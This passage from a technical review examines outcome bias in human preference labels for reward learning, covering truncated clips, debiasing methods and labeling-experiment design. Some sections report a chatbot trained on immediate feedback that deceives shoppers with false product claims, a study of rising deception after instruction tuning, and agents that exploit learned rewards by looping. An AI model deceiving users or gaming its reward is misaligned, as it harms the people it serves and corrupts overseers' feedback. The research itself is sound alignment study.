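Sanchirico also warns that removing a bias can increase errors. If people learn too little from results, an irrational reaction to luck may make up some of the difference, and a policy that removes the reaction then leaves them further from the truth. Sanchirico doubts that Baron and Hershey fully ruled out legitimate learning in their medical cases, since subjects could imagine that the physician knew more about the particular patient. That objection is much weaker for their roulette gambles. In 1992, Hershey and Baron criticized other studies for not showing that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*,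 replied that researchers can study such judgments without settling whether they are biased.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested whether people endorse this use of outcomes. Their subjects read about a farmer who decided against flood protection for workers' lodgings. In one group, 169 people each read a single ending. Those who read that a flood came thought it had been more probable, and the farmer more negligent, than those who read that none came. Another 84 people read about two such farmers side by side, one with a flood and one without. About 80% of them gave a flood the same probability in both cases, to within 5 points out of 100. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the effect in the first group was a mistake, since most people reject it when they can compare the cases.

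The side-by-side test is weaker evidence against learning than it looks. Two farms that differ only in their luck have the same odds, so someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would also give them the same figure. A labeler who sees one good tunnel trip and one bad one should value the tunnel at 3.6 in both clips. Having an expert state the probability reduced the effect of outcomes more than the other methods tested. This finding is more useful for interface design because it supports putting reliable odds in a caption. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the ending had no significant effect.

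### When the system shapes the labeler's expectations

A chatbot can persuade a labeler to expect a good outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this makes it risky to collect feedback before the consequences are known. Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot which television has 8K resolution and rates the conversation straight away. The rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot's answers shape that expectation. Training on such ratings rewards answers that raise expectations, whether or not the answers are true.

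They describe the problem by comparing two averages of the user's utility, meaning how well things turn out by the user's own standards:

foresight value = average utility over the futures the user expects

hindsight value = average utility over the futures a world model predicts

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next. A chatbot can increase the foresight value by misleading the user. If the world model isn't given the conversation, false claims can't make its prediction for a given purchase more favorable. The world model may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the product.

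Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, adds two steps before the feedback. First, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything. Then the world model reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. After both steps, an evaluator compares the service from two chatbots. The evaluator learns only about the item the customer bought in the "partial" version, and about all the options in the "oracle" version.

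Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated store. The chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, and the customer needed one particular feature. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the needed feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, served as both the evaluator and the world model, and the chatbot trained on 10,000 comparisons. The table shows results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with ratings from −1 to 1.

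| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | Customer's actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers loved but that usually sold them the wrong thing. For example, it claimed that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Showing simulated results largely prevented this, even when the same small model served as both chatbot and simulator.

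They then had 200 people shop with chatbots built on a different small model, Llama-3-8B, and trained in the two ways. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and then rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
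| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the item | 64% | 23% |

The strongest evidence for showing outcomes is that people rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the results, although one had served them far worse. If the interface had stopped at the end of the conversation, they could not have told the difference. Truncation works for the van because its caption comes from trip records, but it would fail if the van generated its own caption.

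People tested the finished chatbots, but a simulated evaluator supplied the training feedback. To check the evaluator, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with it in all ten.

Other evidence supports their diagnosis in part. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared language models before and after instruction tuning, which includes training on human feedback. In a housing task where deception could help the model reach its goal, deception rose by 32% in one tuned model and 235% in a larger one. In two cooperative tasks, where accuracy helped the model, it fell by as much as 70% and 24%. Whether feedback encourages deception therefore depends partly on the task's incentives. The comparison can't isolate the effect of when evaluators give feedback, because instruction tuning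 changes other things too.

A chatbot can still mislead when the evaluator sees the result of only one purchase. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so an evaluator who saw only that result would have had no reason to complain. The oracle version also shows the other options, which would have revealed the missed saving.

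### One simulated future is still one draw

Chance played little part in the simulated store. A television either had 8K resolution or it didn't, so hindsight revealed a fact about the product. In the tunnel, a single simulated trip shows only one possible outcome, and a labeler who judges by it rewards luck, as they would after a real trip.

The theoretical result in *RLHS* doesn't remove this problem. It concerns an evaluator who sees N steps of each future and chooses by the logistic rule. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total rewards in the two complete futures. The evaluator's probability of picking A then lies between the values that the logistic rule gives for these two leads:

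R(A) − R(B) ± γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The full version also multiplies the lead by a number for the evaluator's consistency, set to 1 here. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the margin is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. A longer view brings the label closer to what the evaluator would choose after seeing both futures in full. But R(A) and R(B) include any luck in those futures, so the label approaches a judgment of the result.

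Even one simulated outcome can limit the damage from false claims. Suppose a chatbot recommends the tunnel and says that it works 95% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A customer who believes this values the tunnel at 9 and prefers that advice to a recommendation of the road 99% of the time. An evaluator who instead judges by one simulated trip prefers that advice 60% of the time. The ranking is still wrong, but a learner would put the tunnel ahead by 0.4 instead of 5.

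Like the extra trips in a counterfactual display, several draws help more if people average them, and two are enough to put the road first. People may not average what they see, so the interface could show a count of successes and failures instead.

Ten labels based on one trip each use as many simulations as one label based on ten trips, but they still favor the tunnel 60% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) explains why. When something the learner can't see affects each label, ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, which scores an option by how many of the alternatives it beats, averaged over the hidden circumstances. This gives too little weight to extreme values. In one of the paper's examples, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about information on college grants, and the learner undervalues that information. Similarly, the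 tunnel fails on a minority of trips, but the stakes on those trips are high.

The learner could avoid this if it received the simulated ending along with each label. It could then learn how good each ending is and later average over the endings, weighted by their odds, as the partial-return learner does. The reward model in *RLHS* scores only the chatbot's reply and doesn't receive the simulated ending. Simulating more endings also can't correct a world model whose odds are wrong.

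### Correcting the ratings afterward

The other way to keep outcomes in view is to let them influence people's ratings and remove the influence statistically. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, developed such a method for course ratings, because students who get higher grades tend to rate their courses more highly. They assume that each rating is a sum:

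rating = quality of the course + outcome bias + noise

The university knows every student's grade, so it knows which students probably have the more favorable bias, though not by how much. The method searches for the course qualities and individual biases that best explain the ratings, and requires that students with higher grades never have a lower bias than students with lower grades. It minimizes:

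Σ (rating − quality − bias)² + p × Σ bias²

When p is 0, the method attributes as much as it can to bias. When p is very large, it sets the biases to zero and returns each course's plain average. To choose p, it sets aside some ratings, estimates their biases from students with similar grades, and checks which p predicts them best.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough ratings per course, the method finds the true qualities when the ratings contain only bias or only noise. They have no proof for a mixture of the two, which is the realistic case. In simulations where the mix of grades differed greatly between courses, the method beat plain averages whenever there was bias and did worse than them when there was only noise. One test used real grades from ten sections of a statistics course, but its ratings were also simulated.

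Some of these assumptions suit clips of behavior. The designer knows how each trip ended and can reasonably assume that success raises ratings and failure lowers them. But the method also requires many ratings of the same item, and a project may collect only one label per segment. The project could treat every tunnel entry as the same item, but in a game like 2048 the same position may never come up twice. The safe road also has no good or bad draw, so the designer has to guess where its bias belongs in the order.

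A correction for outcome bias can fail when the bias doesn't have the assumed shape. Suppose two tunnels have the same odds of success, but entering the north one deserves a 5 and entering the south one deserves a 6. Raters add 2 points after a success and subtract 2 after a failure. By luck, seven of ten north trips succeed but only three of ten south trips do. The plain averages are 5.8 for north and 5.2 for south, which wrongly ranks the north tunnel first. Wang and colleagues' method returns the same two averages for any value of p, because those averages already satisfy the rule that successes have the higher bias. Their proofs assume a bell-shaped spread of biases that runs from one grade to the next without a gap, while here the bias jumps by 4 points between failures and successes.

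Comparing the ratings of actions that had the same outcome solves this example. The south tunnel leads by 8 to 7 among successes and by 4 to 3 among failures, so it is 1 point better. Wang and colleagues test a related method that uses only the grades found in every course. But comparing within outcomes works only if outcomes shift the ratings of both actions equally, and in König-Kersting and colleagues' study, investment clients reacted much more strongly to results when the adviser had taken a large risk.

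### A correction for comparisons

Preference labels are choices, not ratings, so the correction needs a different form. If the odds are known, the designer can calculate the tunnel's share of the labels separately for successful and failed trips. The designer then uses the logistic rule to convert each share into a lead over the road, and averages the two leads, weighting them by the odds. For labelers with a λ of 0.25, the tunnel's lead is 0 after a success and −5 after a failure. The effects of luck cancel out in the average, which is 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 5 = −2, the true gap.

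| Labelers | Lead from pooling all labels | Lead after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All with λ = 0.25 | −0.8 | −2 |
| All with λ = 0.5 | +0.1 | −2 |
| Half with λ = 0, half with λ = 1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

In the last row, labelers differ, as Loewenfeld's estimates suggest they do. The correction still helps but recovers only half the gap unless the designer can separate the two kinds of labeler. It also depends on rare labels. With a λ of 0.5, people choose a failed tunnel trip only about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a small project can't measure that lead accurately. Wang and colleagues recommend using their method alongside plain averages and gathering more information when the two disagree, which would be sensible here too.

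Both corrections treat the whole effect of the outcome as bias, but when labelers don't know the odds, part of that effect is learning. For example, the labeler who puts the tunnel 1.6 ahead after a success and 0.8 behind after a failure initially expects success 75% of the time. Averaging the two leads with those weights gives 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = +1, the lead before any trips, so the correction would have erased everything the labeler learned.

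The order of the labels could help separate learning from bias. A rational labeler's response to each outcome shrinks quickly, from 2.4 points on the first trip to about 0.3 after ten, while a labeler who judges by outcomes keeps responding as strongly. A designer who records how many outcomes each person has already seen could estimate the bias from the later labels, because by then the person has little left to learn about the tunnel.

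## How much outcome bias the designs remove

Truncation, counterfactual displays and action-quality questions are all meant to keep the ending from swaying labelers. Most of the experiments on preference labels did not measure how well each one does this.

### Same decision, different ending

Measuring outcome bias directly requires two versions of one clip. The van enters the same tunnel with the same odds in both, and the frames are identical until it comes out. Some labelers compare the good-exit version with a safe-road clip, and others compare the bad-exit version with that same safe-road clip.

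outcome shift = share picking the tunnel after a good exit − share picking it after a bad exit

Measuring outcome bias requires that everyone know the odds, because otherwise part of the shift in ratings is reasonable learning from the outcome. Different people also have to see each version, because those who see both tend to give more similar answers. When each of Kneer and Skoczeń's subjects read only one ending to the story about the farmer, a flood raised ratings of blame by 0.70 standard deviations and of deserved punishment by 1.18. When subjects read both endings side by side, the differences were 0.49 and 0.63.

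A small outcome shift isn't enough, because a labeler who clicks at random has none. The experiment also needs a decision shift, which is how far labels move when the ending stays the same and the decision changes. For example, a repair could raise the tunnel's success rate from 60% to 90%, making the tunnel worth 8 instead of 2.

Both shifts are easier to compare as changes in the tunnel's lead over the road than as percentages, because the same change in the lead moves a percentage less near 0 and 100. For a labeler who gives weight λ to results and 1 − λ to the decision, the outcome shift is 20λ and the decision shift is 6(1 − λ).

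| Labelers | Outcome shift | Decision shift |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| λ = 0.5, but half as consistent | 5 | 1.5 |
| λ = 0.25 | 5 | 4.5 |

Suppose labelers start in the top row. An interface that tires or confuses them could move them to the second row, and one that draws their attention to the decision could move them to the third. Both interfaces halve the outcome shift, but only the one that draws attention to the decision improves the labels.

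### What remains to test when the ending is gone

Truncation reduces the outcome shift to zero by construction, because the two versions become the same clip. Measuring the shift is still a good way to find leaks. The designer can group the labels by the hidden ending, and if the tunnel gets better labels in trips that succeeded, something on the screen is revealing the ending.

The main test of truncation is whether it raises the decision shift. If labelers with a λ of 0.5 give all their attention to the decision once the ending is hidden, the decision shift doubles from 3 to 6, and a learner that assumes regret correctly puts the road 2 ahead. If they care about the decision only as much as before, the shift stays at 3 and the learner puts the road just 1 ahead, which ranks it correctly but understates its lead. Brownback and Kuhn's evaluators seemed to respond more to effort when they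 couldn't see the die, though the evidence was not conclusive.

### Why agreement with regret doesn't settle it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well labels fit a preference model. Although regret does not depend on luck, closer agreement with it does not show that outcome bias fell. Labels can move toward regret for other reasons, even while outcome bias grows.

Suppose a project has 100 pairs of clips. Eighty involve no chance, and the other 20 compare the tunnel with the road. Every tunnel clip stops as the van comes out, before any payment. At first, labelers only add up the rewards they see. Both totals are zero on the tunnel pairs, so they guess and agree with regret half the time. Then a new interface teaches them to consider where each clip leaves the van. They get better at the ordinary pairs, but they now judge the tunnel by where the van comes out. They pick the road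 only when the tunnel fails, which is 40% of the time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with regret, 80 ordinary pairs | 65% | 75% |
| Agreement with regret, 20 tunnel pairs | 50% | 40% |
| Agreement with regret, all pairs | 62% | 68% |
| Outcome shift on the tunnel pairs | 0 points | Nearly 100 points |

Overall agreement rises by 6 points, while the labelers go from ignoring the draw to following it completely. With the new interface they learned to value the future, which is part of judging by regret, but in a game of chance this also let luck affect their labels.

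In a game without chance, high agreement with regret is useful evidence that people understand the task and look ahead, but it is not evidence of how they would treat a lucky exit.

### What each study measured

| Design and study | Chance present? | Outcome bias measured directly? | Result | How far it transfers to segment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden result (Brownback and Kuhn) | Yes | Yes | Effect of luck gone by construction; response to effort probably stronger | Moderately: evaluators set fines and did not compare clips |
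| Regret shown beside clips (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | No | No | Labels moved toward regret | Same kind of label, but no luck to ignore |
| Results of both options shown (Loewenfeld's thesis) | Yes | Yes | Bias remained, with no one-result group for comparison | Only a little: bonuses for choosing lotteries |
| Other possible ending described (Kneer and Skoczeń) | Yes | Yes | Effect on blame about halved, and on punishment fell further | Only a little: written stories without odds |
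| Expert states the odds (Kneer and Skoczeń) | Yes | Yes | Effects on blame and punishment nearly halved | Only a little: written stories, but the remedy works as a caption |
| Question about the decision (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | No | No | No clear change | Same kind of label, but no luck to ignore |
| Same question, random tunnels (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Yes | No | No clear change | Closely, but with ten people per group |
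| Training in regret (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | No | No | Labels moved toward regret in the same game, not in a new one | Same kind of label, but no luck to ignore |
| Separate questions about decision and result (the investment-advice experiments) | Yes | Yes | Large bias remained | Only a little: clients rated their satisfaction |

No study in the table combines segment labels with a direct measure of outcome bias. The studies that used clips compared labels with a model, and those that varied the outcome used fines, bonuses, ratings or stories.

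Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment with the other possible ending comes closest to testing a display properly, because it varied both the display and the result. The 321 participants read about the farmer who skipped flood protection. Some read only one ending, with or without a flood, while others read both endings and learned which had happened. The flood's effect on blame was 0.94 standard deviations among those who read one ending and 0.48 among those who read both. Its effect on punishment was 1.22 and 0.44, respectively.

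The test of whether the second ending caused the reduction was statistically significant for punishment (p = 0.003) but just short of significance for blame (p = 0.066). In another story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, the outcome's effect on blame was no longer detectable after people read both endings, but its effect on punishment was still large (0.91).

This result is more favorable to counterfactual displays than those of the lottery experiments, probably because the second ending showed another possible outcome of the same decision rather than the outcome of a different option. But everyone who saw the second ending saw one good result and one bad one, whatever the odds. A display that always pairs a success with a failure could reduce the decision shift along with the outcome shift. Kneer and Skoczeń could not have detected this, because the decision was the same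 in every version of the story.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a new question lowers the tunnel's share of the labels from 60% to 50%. In the running example, that is the point where a regret learner stops preferring the tunnel. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which correspond to the 0.84 and 1.96 in this formula:

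labels per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

This assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice one person gives dozens, and they resemble each other. The within-person correlation measures how strongly, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical labels. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of just 0.05, the number of labels has to grow by this factor:

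1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

That brings the total to about 1,325 labels per condition, from 27 people.

The experiments on wording and training had nine or ten people per condition. At the same correlation, 500 labels from ten people carry as much information as 145 independent ones. A study of that size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a ten-point drop, and can reliably detect only drops of 16 points or more. If a fifth of the pairs involve a tunnel, that threshold rises to about 24 points for those pairs. Giving every group the same pairs, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, helps somewhat, but their finding of no clear change with random tunnels is still weak evidence that the question doesn't work.

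Small studies can also mislead when they find a statistically significant effect. With 145 effective labels, a drop has to exceed 11 points to be significant, so if the true drop is ten points, any significant drop a study measures will be larger than the true one.

Recruiting more people helps much more than collecting more labels from each. If one person's labels have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, any number of them is at most as informative as 20 independent labels. Ten labels each from 56 people are about as informative as 50 each from 27 people, and the total number of labels is less than half as large.

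A correlation of 0.05 may also be too low if labelers divide as sharply as Loewenfeld's evaluators did. If half the labelers follow results and pick the tunnel 60% of the time, and the other half follow regret and pick it 12% of the time, the correlation is about 0.25. The same test then requires about 5,100 labels from 102 people per condition.

### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would cross the interface with the result. It needs a driving simulator with a few dozen tunnel decisions, some good bets and some bad. For each, the simulator would produce one clip where the van comes out well and one where it comes out badly, identical up to the exit. Each labeler would work with one interface:

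- the full clip with a neutral question
- the truncated clip
- the full clip with an expected value or the full spread of outcomes beside it
- the full clip with a question about the decision

Every interface should include a caption with the odds. Stated odds seem to reduce outcome effects by themselves, so if only the truncated clips had a caption, the measured effect of truncation would include the effect of the caption.

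Each labeler should see each decision once, with a randomly chosen ending. If the caption gives the tunnel a 60% chance of working, six labelers in ten should see it succeed, because an even split would make the caption look wrong. Labelers may doubt the caption anyway. In Kneer and Skoczeń's study, an expert put the chance of a flood at 5%, but more than half the subjects still rated it higher. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people systematically underestimate the part chance plays in success and failure. The experiment should therefore end by asking labelers how often they think each tunnel works.

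"Can't tell" answers should stay in the data as half a vote for each clip. If researchers drop them, an interface that changes who gives these answers could seem to change what people prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped them, and in their first training experiment the neutral group gave 27 such answers out of 500, while the group trained in partial return gave 3.

The main result would be the difference in outcome shift between each interface and the plain full clip, with the decision shift reported beside it. Labelers with a λ of 0.25 have an outcome shift of about 49 percentage points. If each person gives 50 labels on tunnel pairs, detecting an interface that halves this shift would take roughly 18 people per interface at a correlation of 0.05, or 68 at 0.25. Detecting a ten-point change would take about 110 people even at the lower correlation. A labeling project could easily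 afford such an experiment.

None of the studies in the table did this. A registered experiment comes close, though it uses fines instead of clips. In *Outcome bias*, Brownback (2023) planned to vary how evaluators see a roll of an eight-sided die. Evaluators always win on a 1 or 2 and always lose on a 7 or 8, and a worker can pay to make the other four numbers win. One display presents all eight numbers as a single random process, and the other separates the numbers the worker controls from the rest. If evaluators stop punishing workers for a 7 or 8 when they see the second display, the bias was probably confusion about what the worker controlled. If they continue, an emotional reaction to losing is more likely, and a clearer display won't remove it.

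In July 2025, Brownback added 240 people with no stake in the roll, to test how luck affects their opinions of the workers. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The trial's sample-size calculation, labeled naive in the registry, also shows the danger of counting labels instead of people. For one measure, it gives 182 observations, or five people, because each person makes 40 choices. If each person's choices had a correlation of 0.05, those observations would carry only as much information as about 62 independent ones. The planned sample is much larger than five because other measures required 233 people.

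AI systems that work as labelers may have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias of language models that judge answers. The model may ignore a faulty step and consider only whether the final result is correct. This differs slightly from outcome bias, because a correct answer is usually some evidence of sound reasoning, whereas a judge who knows the odds learns nothing about the reasoning from a lucky tunnel exit.

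The tunnel experiment would be easy to run on such a model. It can judge each ending in a separate session with no memory of the other, which no human labeler can do. But all of one model's labels come from a single labeler, so a general conclusion about AI labelers would require testing many different models. The question about people would remain open.

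## What the labels lose

Hiding a clip's ending can keep luck out of the label, but the learner may then be unable to tell one reward from another, and the label depends more on what the labeler believes about the world. Hiding outcomes or showing alternative ones can also change label informativeness (how much a label narrows down the reward function) and the labelers' workload.

### Telling the endings apart

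Suppose every tunnel clip stops before the exit, with the odds in the caption. Write r(win) for the reward after a good exit and r(loss) for the reward after a bad one. Labelers pick the tunnel 12% of the time, so a learner that uses the road's 4 as a reference point can infer one fact:

0.6 × r(win) + 0.4 × r(loss) = 2

The true rewards of 10 and −10 fit this equation, but so do 6 and −4, or 2 and 2. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because all of these pairs predict the same 12%.

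The ambiguity is harmless while the tunnel works 60% of the time, because the road is worth 2 more than the tunnel under every solution. It matters once the tunnel is repaired. The van in the first section had learned a value of 2 for both endings, and it kept to the road when the tunnel was worth 9.

Labels from a second tunnel with different odds settle the matter, as long as it has the same two endings. If it works 90% of the time, it is worth 8, and the only rewards that fit both tunnels are 10 and −10. In general:

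r(win) − r(loss) = (difference in the tunnels' values) / (difference in their odds)

Here that is (8 − 2) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 20. The odds need to be far apart because dividing by a small difference magnifies errors. If the learner's estimate of the difference in values is off by 0.3, the answer is off by 1 when the odds are 30 points apart and by 6 when they are 5 points apart.

A caption can ask labelers to suppose that the tunnel works nine times in ten, so the second tunnel doesn't have to exist. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used choices between gambles like this to measure how much better one outcome is than another instead of just ranking them. Knox and colleagues point out that labelers who judge by regret are also choosing between gambles. Their labels can therefore show the relative sizes of rewards even if the labelers never make a mistake.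 Perfectly consistent labelers would switch from the road to the tunnel when the probability in the caption passed 70%, which means that the difference in reward between the road and the bad exit is 7/3 of the difference between the good exit and the road (14 against 6).

When labelers see the results, their labels can separate the two rewards without any change in the odds, because they compare each ending with the road separately. But perfectly consistent labelers then reveal only the order of the outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy describe a way around this, which is to use clips that cover many trips, so that the share of good exits takes the place of the odds. Ten tunnel trips with seven good exits add up to 40, the same as ten road trips, while six good exits add up to only 20 and eight to 60. Labelers who compared the totals of such clips would reveal the same 70% break-even point, but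 they would have to watch twenty trips for every label.

### What the regret proof guarantees

Knox and colleagues prove that regret labels can identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, meaning that the same policies are optimal under both. This is consistent with the tunnel example, where regret labels can't distinguish 10 and −10 from 2 and 2. At 60%, both pairs make the road the right choice, so both count as correct.

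Only segments made entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so a complete set of labels ranks them above all others and shows which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the labels must rank the same segments highest, so it makes the same actions optimal.

The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. Labelers must prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when regret is equal. The learner must assume that they do and be free to choose any reward function. Every possible pair of segments of the chosen length must appear infinitely often. The guarantee also covers only the environment the labels came from, so it no longer holds if that environment changes, as when someone repairs the tunnel.

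Truncation removes information about the separate endings from the labels only if the labeler would have responded to those endings. A labeler who already judges by regret would not have, so their labels lose no information.

Knox and colleagues also prove that partial-return labels can fail to identify the best policy in three situations. One is when labelers are perfectly consistent, and this failure can occur even in a deterministic task. Suppose a van can end its trip with one move that has a penalty of 10 or with two moves that have a penalty of 4 each. The two moves are better because their penalties total 8. If each had a penalty of 6, the total would be 12 and the single move would be better. A labeler who compares single moves prefers the one with the smaller penalty in both cases, so the labels are identical.

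Another is when trips vary in length, which is why the partial-return learner in the first training experiment needed clips that ended early. The last is when the learner doesn't know the discount factor and each clip has only one move, so no clip shows a delay before a reward. A reward of 10 two moves from now beats 8 now if the factor is 0.95 (10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.0) but not if it is 0.8 (6.4).

A project can avoid all three. Partial-return labels determine how every reward compares with every other if labelers make mistakes at the rate the logistic rule predicts, all trips have the same length, and the learner knows the discount factor. That is more than the regret proof guarantees, and the van could use this information after a repair.

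### When the labeler is wrong about the world

A labeler who thinks the tunnel succeeds 80% of the time values it at 6 and picks it over the road 88% of the time. A learner that assumes regret, and assumes the labeler knows the true success rate of 60%, can only fit these choices by adjusting the rewards. If it already has the correct r(loss) of −10, it infers that r(win) is 16.7 instead of 10, mistaking the labeler's false belief about the tunnel for a stronger preference for winning.

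A visible ending prevents this, because labelers don't need to know the odds to compare a finished tunnel trip with a finished road trip. But many clips stop before the task ends, so labelers' beliefs about what happens next affect their choices even when nothing is deliberately hidden. In the treasure example from Marklund and Van Roy, the labeler's choice depended on whether they thought the grid wrapped around. Partial return doesn't depend on these beliefs. Each step subtracts 1, so the shorter clip, which leaves by the left edge, always scores higher.

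A bootstrapped-return learner has to infer both the rewards and W, the labeler's estimates of what follows a clip. It can separate them because W depends only on where a clip ends. When two clips end in the same place, W cancels, and any preference between them must come from the rewards along the way.

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. It rests on two axioms:

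- Some reward function describes the labeler's preferences between gambles over complete, endless futures. The labeler prefers the gamble with the higher expected total reward.
- The labeler imagines some way the future will unfold, and prefers clip A to clip B exactly when A followed by that future is better than B followed by that future. The imagined future can be wrong, but it must be one where the clip's end state stops mattering in the long run.

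Given these axioms, some combination of rewards and estimates reproduces all the labeler's choices between clips, and in every such combination the rewards rank complete futures as the labeler would. With enough labels, the learner therefore recovers the labeler's goals despite the labeler's wrong beliefs, and can pursue them using better information about the odds. The second axiom excludes some labelers, such as one who ignores the future entirely, but Marklund and Van Roy show that the model can cover them if imaginary states and actions are added.

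The method needs clips that include outcomes, as Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge. If the clip stops before the exit and the labeler believes the chance of success is b, the label depends on this value:

b × r(win) + (1 − b) × r(loss)

A value of 6 could come from possible rewards of 10 and −10 with an 80% belief that the first will occur, or from rewards of 16.7 and −10 with a 60% belief. Labelers' values alone don't show which combination produced them, so a truncated clip needs a caption that labelers trust.

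Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two simulated labelers. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. They labeled short clips differently, yet the learner recovered the same rewards from each. It needed about 15,000 labels to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues collected about an eighth as many labels from people, for a grid with four times as many cells. Marklund and Van Roy's learner was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, especially when the labeler's estimates of the future were large compared with the rewards.

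They also worked out which learners recover the right goals from unlimited labels:

| What labelers judge | Partial-return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In the row for regret with correct beliefs, "yes" means only that the learned rewards lead to the right behavior in the present environment, as in Knox and colleagues' proof. The row for regret with wrong beliefs shows a drawback of action-quality questions. If such a question gets people to judge the decision, and they are wrong about the odds, none of these learners can recover what those people want.

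### Short clips and guesses about the future

Labels on shorter clips depend more on the labeler's guess about what comes next. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put a number on this. Their segments end like a truncated clip, after an action but before its result, and the labeler adds a guess about the value of that last action. They then use the labels to estimate how well the agent's current policy performs. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most:

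(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

L is the number of steps in a segment, N is the total number of steps the labelers watch, γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest error in a labeler's guess. With one step per segment, all of ν remains. With ten steps and a γ of 0.9, 39% of it remains, but the first term is about three times as large because the labelers see fewer segments. More labels shrink the first term but not the second.

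Assmus and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a simulated running robot and simulated labels. The more steps the labeler could watch, the longer the best segment length was. This conflicts with the advice to show one decision per clip when chance acts at every step. A designer who follows that advice needs to keep ν small by using reliable captions and decisions whose consequences soon become clear.

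The learner can also be wrong about the world. If it thinks the tunnel works 75% of the time, it will misread even labels from people who know the true odds. With r(loss) at −10, it would infer an r(win) of 6 instead of 10. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive an error bound for a learner that must infer hidden states from a learned model. More comparisons shrink one part of the bound but not another, which depends on the model's accuracy.

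### When the learner mistakes means for ends

Clips that stop early cause a different problem for a learner that assumes partial return. Suppose each clip ends as the van turns into the customer's street, before the delivery. Labelers like these clips because a delivery is about to happen. The learner interprets their preference as a response to reward already received, so it assigns the reward to being in the street. If the van can circle the block, it collects more reward by doing so repeatedly than by making the delivery, which ends the trip.

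*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves a general version of this. Suppose labelers follow bootstrapped return, the learner assumes they follow partial return, and each pair compares two single moves from the same state. With unlimited labels that link all the states, the learned reward for each state is the labeler's estimate of that state's future value, plus a constant.

An agent trained on the learned reward can end up with the worst possible true average reward. In the paper's main example, the agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move on to a goal with a reward of M, which returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on and averages ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) per step, or about 1.6 if ε is 0.1 and M is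 20. The agent trained on the learned reward stays on the stepping stone, because it can rarely reach the goal but can collect the stepping stone's high learned reward at every step. Its true average is −1. Mixing even a little value into the reward has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Researchers trained an agent on learned rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there.

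A learner that assumes bootstrapped return avoids this by attributing the labeler's enthusiasm to W. But the separation has to be very good, because even a slight mixture can cause the failure.

### How much one label can show

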